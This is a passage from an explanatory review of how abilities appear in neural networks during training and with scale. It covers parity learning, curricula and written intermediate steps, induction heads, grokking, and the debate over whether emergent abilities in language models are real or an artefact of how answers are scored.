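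The signal is much fainter with more inputs. Barak and colleagues show that for a neuron of this kind, with n inputs and an even number k of hidden bits, the gap between relevant and irrelevant weights is about n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting that gap takes about n^(k−1) examples, which is why the amount of training needed stays near the bound.

Once the relevant weights start to grow, they reinforce one another. The paper analyses a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each covering its own share of the inputs, including one hidden bit. Under gradient flow, the relevant weights grow as they do early on in the product of parts. With three or more hidden bits and many inputs, the error stays at 49 percent or above for nearly all of training.

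The experiments also provide evidence against random guessing. A random guesser is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any particular later one, yet in a million runs no network learned the task near the start of training. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when trained on different examples. Widening the network eventually stopped speeding up learning, whereas adding more guessers would keep shortening the search.

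Barak and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance rose gradually during the plateau, in a pattern that distinguished learning a parity from training on noise, so it is a progress measure. However, all this evidence comes from small problems, and training time grew more steeply with n on larger ones. The paper's proof for ordinary ReLU networks requires specially chosen starting weights and batches of about nᵏ examples.

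### Easier inputs first

A parity has no easier terms of its own, but a teacher can supply them by choosing the inputs. Suppose each bit is 1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, so its average is 0.5. If the answer is x₁x₂x₃, the average of x₁ times the answer is 0.25. If x₁ and the answer were unrelated but had the same averages, it would be 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625. The difference of 0.1875 shows that x₁ is relevant. For an irrelevant bit such as x₄, the difference is zero.

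In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) study datasets with a few easy inputs and many ordinary ones. A curriculum that starts with the easy inputs lets a two-layer network learn a parity in about n steps. If fewer than one example in n⁴ is easy and the network sees them in random order, a network of similar size needs at least about n² steps. This lower bound assumes that the parity depends on at least six bits and that the gradient has some noise. The team could not prove the bound for ordinary training without added noise, but in their experiments the curriculum helped in a wider range of settings.

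The teacher doesn't have to know which bits matter, because counting the bits that are on is enough to pick out the easy inputs. But the dataset must contain enough of these inputs, so the curriculum reduces the number of training steps but not the amount of data needed. With n = 100 bits, one example in n⁴ is one in 100 million.

### Writing out the intermediate answers

A teacher who knows the hidden bits can help much more by writing out a chain of partial answers. In the setup of *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the input might be 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with bits 1, 2 and 4 hidden. The parity of bit 1 is 0, the parity of bits 1 and 2 is 1, and the parity of all three is 0. A transformer learns to write 0, 1, 0 instead of only the final 0.

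Each new value depends only on the previous value and one new bit. If the previous value is 0, the next value equals the new bit, and if it is 1, the next value is the opposite of that bit. Given the previous value, the new bit correlates perfectly with the correct output, so training has a gradient to follow in learning each step of the computation.

Wen and colleagues prove that a network with limited memory needs exponentially many examples in k to learn the parity of k out of n bits from the final answers alone. When the examples also include the written intermediate steps, the number needed grows almost in proportion to n. Experiments with 30 bits showed the same contrast. A one-layer transformer can represent the parity either way, so the written steps help by making the solution easier to find.

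Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, break the parity of the hidden bits into a tree of two-way parities. Eight hidden bits require seven of these: four to combine the bits in pairs, two to combine those results, and one to produce the answer. Their largest experiment hid 32 of 64 bits. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose those 32, but even the last step of the tree only has to pick two of the 94 values before it, which leaves 4,371 possibilities.

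They compared several ways of training a one-layer transformer on this task:

- With only the final answer as the target, the model stayed at chance.
- With every intermediate answer as a target, but with the model building on its own earlier outputs, early mistakes spread and the final answer stayed at chance.
- When training supplied the correct earlier answers at each step, which researchers call teacher forcing, the model solved the task. The theory shows that one carefully sized gradient step can be enough.
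- The model also succeeded without teacher forcing when a filter blocked the later steps until the earlier ones had become informative. Its loss then fell in stages, one for each level of the tree.

Kim and Suzuki made the task easier by giving their network a fixed function that turns the average of two signs into their product, so the network had to learn only which values to combine.

Later work varies how much of the chain the model receives. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that revealing one bit of a three-way parity leaves a two-way parity, and the conjectured number of steps falls from about n² to about n. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) treats the parity of the first hidden bit, the first two, and so on as a series of subtasks. Process rewards can play a similar role in reinforcement learning.

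The written steps may also be temporary. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a curriculum that first trains a model to write the whole chain, then shortens the chain in phases, aiming for the model to eventually produce the final answer directly. But its network has a built-in function that computes parity, so the design doesn't show that an ordinary language model could absorb the steps the same way.

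### How far natural data resembles a staircase

The exact parity problem assumes perfectly balanced, independent bits, but natural data is seldom so balanced. A small imbalance gives a useful signal only when the parity involves few variables. If each bit averages 0.1 instead of zero, the signal that marks a hidden bit is about 0.01 for a three-way parity, and detecting it takes roughly 10,000 examples. For a ten-way parity, the signal is about 10⁻⁹ and detecting it would take roughly 10¹⁸ examples.

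Some indirect evidence suggests that practical tasks have easier stages. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues cite Kalimeris and colleagues (2019), who observed that networks first fit the best linear classifier and then learn functions of increasing complexity. A staircase would produce this order, but a network could also learn simple patterns first without needing them to learn the complex ones.

Wen and colleagues tested pretrained language models on GSM-8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Written solutions led to sparser attention, with each position drawing on fewer earlier ones, as in their parity experiments. That fits the idea that written reasoning breaks a problem into steps with few dependencies, but the experiments didn't measure how much harder the problems would be to learn without those steps. People write out intermediate steps in textbooks, proofs and commented programs,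 so text probably contains some of the easier steps that models can learn on the way to harder tasks.

Other tasks probably have no easier subtasks that help a network learn them. Several encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of learning parities from noisy labels, and would be insecure if partial knowledge of the hidden bits gave an easily detectable advantage. Barak and colleagues leave open how far tasks such as language processing and programming contain helpful subtasks. Researchers could test this directly by removing the simpler material from a natural dataset and checking whether a network still learned the harder skill, much as Lenski and colleagues withheld the rewards for simpler functions in Avida.

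## What happens inside a network when a capability appears suddenly?

In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, the weights moved in a distinctive pattern long before the error fell. Something similar may explain the jumps that researchers see when training a language model, but a curve of scores can't show whether it does. Researchers have to find the part of the network that produces the capability and measure it in checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The mechanism they have studied most closely continues repeated text.

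### Attention heads and the induction circuit

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token's position. An attention head updates the list at one position with information from other positions, usually earlier ones. It computes a matching score for each of those positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, called the head's attention pattern, and uses these weights to average the information. For example, scores of 3, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045.

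Suppose a text has mentioned "Marta Kowalski" and the latest word is again "Marta". If each name is one token, a transformer can predict "Kowalski" with two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "Kowalski" records that it follows "Marta". In the later layer, an induction head at the second "Marta" matches that record, gives most of its attention to "Kowalski" and makes that word more probable. Neither head helps with this prediction alone, because the induction head works by matching the record that the previous-token head adds.

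In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied how this circuit forms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes their results. Olsson's team measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which isolates what the model gains from the extra context. This score improved sharply between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had only a small bump.

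To test whether the circuit caused the improvement, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the previous-token step as part of its attention calculation. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the jump came earlier.

### What has to be in place first

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) broke the circuit into parts that gradient descent learns smoothly. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled handwritten characters followed by an unlabelled one that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy first levelled off at 50 percent, when the networks had learned to answer with one of the two labels in the input but not to pick the correct one. It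 then jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

The team next held chosen computations at their correct values throughout training and let the network learn only the rest. This pointed to three parts:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
- matching the unlabelled character to the right record
- copying the label found there to the output

The loss fell smoothly from the start when the network had to learn only the copying, and almost as smoothly when it had to learn only the matching. When two or more parts remained to be learned, the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly. Singh and colleagues explain this with a product of three vectors, a larger version of the product of parts, in which each part has little effect while the others are weak.

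The three parts also explain why two changes delayed the jump. When the researchers used more kinds of character, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying. When they used more labels, it took longer to learn copying but not matching.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds nearly the same three parts by tracking 19 quantities that summarise the weights of a small transformer. The three that grow large correspond to attending to the preceding item, finding the matching label and outputting it. The induction head forms just as quickly, or slightly faster, without the other 16.

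In natural text, the size of each training batch and the length of each text largely determine when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of training tokens needed as

N ≈ 573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of texts per update and C is the number of tokens in each. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens (2,800 updates) for batches of 16 and about 410 million tokens (780 updates) for batches of 512. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights, and three random seeds gave similar timings in the settings the team repeated. Induction heads didn't form at all with texts of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short texts contain too few repeated word pairs.

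### Grokking in modular addition

In the jumps described so far, the training loss is nearly flat and then drops. Researchers call this abrupt learning. In grokking, the network already gets its training examples right but stays near chance on examples it has not seen. After much more training on the same examples, it starts to get the unseen ones right too. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that these two delays concern different measurements, so a theory of why the training loss stalls doesn't explain grokking. To do so, it would also have to explain why the test score stays low once the training score is high.

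Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a grokked network does modular addition, the addition on a circle that Kunin and colleagues also studied. On a circle of 20 positions, each position takes up 18 degrees. The number 15 is then at 270 degrees and 8 is at 144. These add up to 414 degrees, which is the same direction as 54 degrees, or position 3. The network represents each number by sines and cosines, and it combines them with trigonometric identities such as

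cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Once the researchers understood the finished mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present in earlier checkpoints. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of the findings, the network first memorised the training examples. The trigonometric circuit then grew gradually, while accuracy on unseen examples hardly changed. It rose sharply when this circuit took over from the memorised answers. The network then lost the components that had stored those answers, a phase known as clean-up.

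### The role of weight decay

Weight decay can change a network during training even after it answers every training example correctly. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 1 and correct output 2. Weights of 3 and −1 fit this example. But if the true rule is to add the inputs, the model is wrong on inputs 1 and 0, where it gives 3 instead of 1.

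Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the training error, so gradient descent on the error alone would leave the weights at 3 and −1. Weight decay pulls both towards zero, while the training example keeps their sum near 2, so both drift towards 1. With a step size η of 0.1 and a weight decay λ of 0.01, the difference between them shrinks by 0.1% per step. The error on the new inputs falls from 2 to 0.1 in about 3,000 steps, or about 30,000 if the weight decay is ten times weaker. If only answers within 0.1 count as correct, the score jumps at the end of this gradual drift.

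In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) exactly solves linear models with this kind of drift. When weight decay is weak, the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, reduces the number of steps. Kim also finds the predicted scaling in networks trained on modular addition. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives the same dependence on ηλ from a different theory and supports it with a large grid of trained networks.

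*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports how often networks grokked modular addition at different strengths of weight decay, with ten runs at each.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
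| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none |

Stronger weight decay sped up grokking only within a range. Decay that is too strong can prevent a network from fitting even the training examples, much as it stopped a mechanism from forming in the product of parts.

Varma and colleagues (2023) describe grokking as a competition between two circuits that both fit the training data. The circuit that implements the general rule needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs, so weight decay favours it. This explains why gradient descent would move from one solution to another, which the earlier example of two correct multiplication methods left unexplained. According to Barez and colleagues, the account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general rule loses it when trained further on too few examples.

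Weight decay may not be essential, however, since delayed generalisation can also occur without it in the model studied in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe grokking as a change in how the network learns. At first it fits the data mostly with the features that its random starting weights happen to provide, and only later does it develop features suited to the task. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) argues that just before generalisation, the network's internal activity concentrates into fewer directions, and that this is the event that precedes generalisation, not a change in the size of the weights. These accounts could all be partly right, since weight decay might drive the change in features.

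Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large language models. Training on language uses far more data and fewer passes over it than grokking experiments do.

### Capabilities that arrive at random times

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for abrupt learning in Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints. It uses models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, with ten random seeds at each size. For most of the 143,000 training steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

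One test gave the model a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit. The model had the capability once the correct digit was its most probable next token. Models of the same size reached this point at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million succeeded, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

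Three other tasks showed the same general trends. In one, the model had to complete a word that had appeared earlier as the two tokens "atten" and "tion". In another, it had to continue a numbered list. In the third, it had to name the right person to finish a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In the runs the team examined closely, the probability of the correct token stayed low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous score, so the jump isn't merely a result of marking answers right or wrong.

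To find out what had changed, the researchers copied attention patterns backwards in time:

1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the capability and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one, and noted how much the probability of the correct token rose.
3. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effects and replaced their patterns together.

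This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. No single head was responsible. Copying the digits required both a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern, and the heads that formed these patterns had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump. In the task with John and Mary, one head already favoured names but put much of its weight on John. After the jump, most of that weight was on Mary.

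The checkpoints are so far apart that a change taking a billion tokens would look instantaneous. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) lists about 2 million tokens per Pythia step, so neighbouring checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart, have about 2 billion tokens between them. That is nearly as long as the whole period in which induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models.

The main tests also used only one prompt for each task, and other prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. In the models with 410 million weights, the sets of important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by an average of 23 percent, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. If every prompt has its own jump, the average score over many prompts could still rise gradually. Each test showed the sudden appearance of one correct answer, which is weaker evidence than reliable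 success on a kind of task.

The random timing may still be consistent with Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form, which doesn't include model size, because the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues measured the strongest induction head on random repeated sequences, whereas Baherwani and colleagues measured answers to particular prompts, which may also depend on other heads. A common early mechanism could form at a predictable time in nearly every run while less common skills appear at scattered times.

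### Supplying the right attention pattern

Nobody knows in advance which attention pattern a network should learn for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built a task from small parities, called the linear map. The input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits is the parity of three input bits. The positions of those three bits differ between outputs but stay fixed throughout training, so the network has to learn where to attend for each output.

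The loss of a one-layer transformer with eight heads stayed flat for long periods between sharp drops, and each drop came from learning one output bit. At one of these drops, two heads went from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct positions for that bit. Networks with different random starts learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

The team then added a bonus to every head's matching scores at the correct positions. The plateaus disappeared, and the networks learned the task almost at once. When each output depended on eight of the 16 bits, a network without the bonus made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but one with it learned the task in under 1,000. Computing the parity was therefore easy once the network attended to the right bits.

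The number of possible combinations of bits may explain which versions were hardest. There are 560 ways to choose three of 16 bits and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. Networks given 16 bits had the most trouble when outputs depended on about half of them. With 32 bits, they almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

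Longer inputs also delayed learning when the pattern was simple. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, through a rule the network had to infer. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. When the correct pattern was supplied, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any row length.

Adding attention heads helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so a network with more heads is more likely to find the right one. This might explain why larger Pythia models acquire capabilities earlier, although those models differ in other ways. Also, the patterns in the artificial tasks depend on fixed positions, while an induction head has to find its target by content, so learning these patterns may not be as hard or as easy as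 learning an induction head.

### Grammar in BERT and stages hidden in the loss

BERT, an older language model, learns to fill in hidden words. According to Barez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that some of its attention heads came to follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. These patterns appeared abruptly, during a sharp drop in the training loss, and accuracy on a grammar test rose only afterwards. When the researchers suppressed the patterns, the model acquired the grammatical capability later.

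Other changes don't show up in the loss curve, and one way to find them is to measure the shape of the loss landscape around the current weights. The local learning coefficient describes how quickly the region of nearly equal loss shrinks as the allowed extra loss decreases. Suppose the loss near a minimum is w². The extra loss stays below ε as long as w is within √ε of the minimum, so making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the region 100 times narrower. If the loss is w⁴, the region becomes only 10 times narrower.

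The coefficient is the power of ε that determines the region's size, which is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. With many weights, the size is a volume instead of a width. A lower coefficient means that more of the possible changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, which researchers treat as a sign of a simpler solution. In the earlier two-weight model, where w₁w₂ should equal 1, the coefficient at a solution is ½ because the loss stays the same along the curve of solutions. It would be 1 if the loss curved upwards in both directions.

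*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post about a 2024 paper by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, applies this measure to a two-layer language model with 3 million weights. The researchers estimated the coefficient at every checkpoint and marked a boundary wherever its curve levelled off, which gave five stages. The model learned pairs of adjacent tokens, then longer phrases, then the first part of the induction circuit, then the rest of the circuit, and finally settled. Separate measurements of the model's behaviour and attention heads matched these stages, although they did not appear as a series of plateaus in the loss.

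The post acknowledges that the method goes beyond its theory. The coefficient is properly defined at a point where all the slopes are zero, and a language model in training never comes close to such a point. The researchers also could not explain why the coefficient fell during the third stage.

### Capabilities that fade while the loss falls

Some small transformers gain in-context learning and then lose it as their training loss falls. Barez and colleagues report that regularisation, such as weight decay, affects how long the ability lasts. They also report that a language model's predictions match human reading times best around when induction heads and grammatical attention patterns form. The match then gets worse, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

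Individual predictions can also get worse. Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on each of a million tokens through five training runs. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, some of these losses suddenly rose or fell, at similar points in different runs. The training loss is an average, so it can fall while the loss on one token rises, and such a rise doesn't show that the search crossed a barrier.

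A network can keep a capability while the parts that produce it change. Xu examined ten checkpoints from each of three language models that use about a billion weights at a time. Induction circuits formed within roughly the first 2 percent of training. Of the attention heads that belonged to the circuit when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third belonged at both times. Some early induction heads came to attend mainly to the first token and stopped contributing. Others switched to detecting repeated tokens and remained important to the circuit.

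### Which jumps were gradual underneath

Grokking in modular addition is the best-established case of a capability that appears suddenly but develops gradually inside the network, because researchers know the finished algorithm and can follow its formation. The evidence on induction heads mostly suggests gradual development too. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares several measures of the induction circuit in a small two-layer model. Most of the change in the usual scores came after step 8,500, but the connection between the previous-token heads and the induction heads had been strengthening since about step 2,000, though at a different rate after step 8,500.

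*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the training samples that contribute most to induction heads are spread evenly through training, even though the heads' scores jump. The researchers replaced the influential samples in a 100-step window around the jump with influential samples from earlier or later in training, and the heads still developed. They also developed when the researchers blocked 95 percent of the samples in that window. The jump therefore doesn't depend on special text arriving at the right moment.

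Some sudden improvements in a model's answers may come from its last step of computation, the readout, which turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every possible next token. The model has to learn this step during training too. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could match verbs to singular and plural subjects. By training step 512, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether the subject was singular or plural with almost perfect accuracy, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance.

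In the Pythia models that He and colleagues studied, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600. To test its influence, they trained small models, varying only the readout's step size. A faster readout closed a similar gap sooner and barely affected the final loss, though they ran each setting only once. An early jump in a model's answers can therefore come after the model first encodes the relevant information. This matters less for jumps late in training, when the readout has largely caught up.

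Other jumps have not been shown to be gradual inside the network. In the linear map task, the attention patterns changed about as abruptly as the loss, and the grammatical patterns in BERT also appeared abruptly. Neither result rules out a fainter build-up, since a pattern can look uniform while the weights behind it are already changing, as they do in parity learning. For the Pythia capabilities, the checkpoints are too far apart to tell whether the internal change was gradual.

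Even a gradual build-up may be hard to recognise before the jump. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, because researchers usually study the completed mechanism first and then look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints.

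## Do capabilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Researchers also use "emergence" for jumps between models of different sizes, where small models fail at a task and larger ones succeed. Each model comes from a separate search with its own random starting weights, so the jump shows how a network's size affects what a search is likely to reach, rather than a step taken within a single search.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Typically, scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise well above it, so extrapolating from small models would not predict the rise. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work. In the cases below, the model saw at most a few solved examples in its input and had no further training on the task.

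| Task | Model family | Weights at which scores rose |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting numbers with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion |

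A larger model may succeed at a task where a smaller one failed. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later succeeded without the major changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues say these sizes can vary. LaMDA, another model family, needed 68 billion weights for a set of arithmetic problems that GPT-3 could handle with 13 billion. Better training data might lower the threshold further. Intermediate steps also matter, as they did for parities. LaMDA models with only 40 million weights got better at adding eight-digit numbers when researchers trained them to write out their working.

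### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps in capability come from how researchers score answers. If only exact matches count, an answer with nine of ten tokens correct gets no credit.

Suppose the correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of an exact match is then p¹⁰, and the expected number of wrong tokens is 10(1 − p).

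| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 3 percentage points to the exact-match score, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. Small test sets exaggerate the contrast. On a 100-question test, a model with a true score of 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of getting every question wrong, and would then seem to lack the ability altogether.

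Errors on different tokens are not really independent, but the formula matched the general pattern in GPT-3. Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of the model on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers with four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact matches.

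The team also reviewed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues took many of their examples. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities Wei had identified there appeared when performance was scored either by exact match or by whether the model gave the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

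Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created a jump by changing how they scored image classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy improved gradually with size, but the new score gave credit only when a classifier got several images in a row right. By their counts, BIG-Bench has 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations. They add that with so many, a few may look abrupt by chance.

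### What the objection leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already considered in 2022 whether the lack of partial credit explained the jumps. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because many classification tasks also showed jumps.

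Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp cutoff. If a question has two options and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer flips from wrong to right. However, the average over a whole test will jump only if many questions cross the cutoff at about the same model size, and the cutoff alone doesn't explain why they would.

The objection explains how a gradual rise in per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.99 can look abrupt, but not how larger networks learn to get more tokens right.

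Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* collected other responses. Wei has argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, so exact match is the appropriate score. The computer scientist Tianshi Li pointed out that the objection gives no way to predict which scores will jump or when. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that some jumps remain on continuous scores and in single-step tasks.

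Schaeffer and colleagues say that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models. Baherwani and colleagues found that jumps on a continuous measure also occur within single training runs.

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but improves steadily on a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

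### Two clusters of outcomes at one size

Studies of emergence usually compare one training run per size, because repeating a large run costs too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed within each size. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

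At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some networks doing well on the longer numbers and others failing. Larger networks were more likely to be in the better cluster. The table illustrates this effect with invented numbers, where every successful network scores 90 percent and the rest score zero.

| Network size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
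| Small | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, although no network scores near 27 or 54 percent. A laboratory that trained one network of each size would have about a 71 percent chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 90 percent, and the size at which it happened would depend on luck. In about a quarter of cases, the laboratory would see a larger network fail after a smaller one had succeeded.

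Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast in their addition networks. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average score changed gradually. However, the cluster of highly successful runs appeared suddenly when networks reached three layers in one series and two attention heads per layer in the other. The team takes these sizes to be the minimum capacity the task requires. Success became the most common outcome only at larger sizes, so a study with one run per size could greatly overestimate the minimum.

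The results still formed two clusters when the team replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. All-or-nothing scoring therefore did not cause the clusters.

To study language models without training them from scratch, the researchers took two pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the last attention layer and the readout to random values, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mixture, the smaller models split into two groups. One scored near zero because its answers did not follow the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The larger models all scored around 25 percent or higher. The split was therefore mainly between models that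 had learned the answer format and models that had not, and learning the format is much simpler than learning to answer the questions correctly.

In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while a simpler but wrong rule moves "doesn't" because it comes first. The questions in the training data fitted both rules. In one setting, networks with three layers scored around 70 percent on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most of the 80 networks scored 100 percent and some scored zero. The extra layers made each network more consistent, but chance still affected which rule it learned.

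Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models tend to learn the necessary attention patterns earlier, so increasing a model's size may make it more likely that the capability appears before training ends. But those models were small, and repeated runs at the scale of today's largest models would be extremely expensive. It is therefore hard to determine how much luck contributed to the jumps that Wei and colleagues listed.

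### When larger models do worse

Scores sometimes fall as models grow and then recover as they grow further, a pattern researchers call U-shaped scaling. Zhao and colleagues describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger language models did worse. When researchers later tested even larger models, scores on most of the winning tasks went back up.

Average accuracy can fall and then rise as models grow because the odds that a training run succeeds change. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60. As they widened four-layer networks, average accuracy fell and then rose. Among the runs that got more than half the sequences right, accuracy kept improving with width, but the share of such runs fell before recovering.

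Suppose successful runs score 80, 85 and 90 percent at three increasing network widths, and failed runs score zero. If 50, 30 and 80 percent of the runs succeed, the average scores are 40, 26 and 72 percent. The middle width has a lower average than the smallest, even though its successful networks score higher.

This dip is not a barrier in the loss landscape. The networks at each width started from new random weights, so none had to pass through the worse results to reach the better ones.

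### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, roughly as a power of the number of weights. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this smooth curve is the sum of many abrupt gains. It treats a network's knowledge as a set of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and networks learn the most frequently useful ones first.

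The model assumes that the k-th most common skill is useful on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number. If each example depends on one skill, and learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the skill applies, then the average loss after n skills is about

Lₙ ≈ a + c × n^−α

Here a is the lowest possible loss and c is a constant.

Suppose that α = 1 and that an example's loss falls from 1 to 0 when the network learns the relevant skill. The most common skill then applies to 61 percent of examples, and the fiftieth most common to only 0.024 percent.

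| Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on examples that need skill 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 49 | 0.0123 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.0120 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0 |

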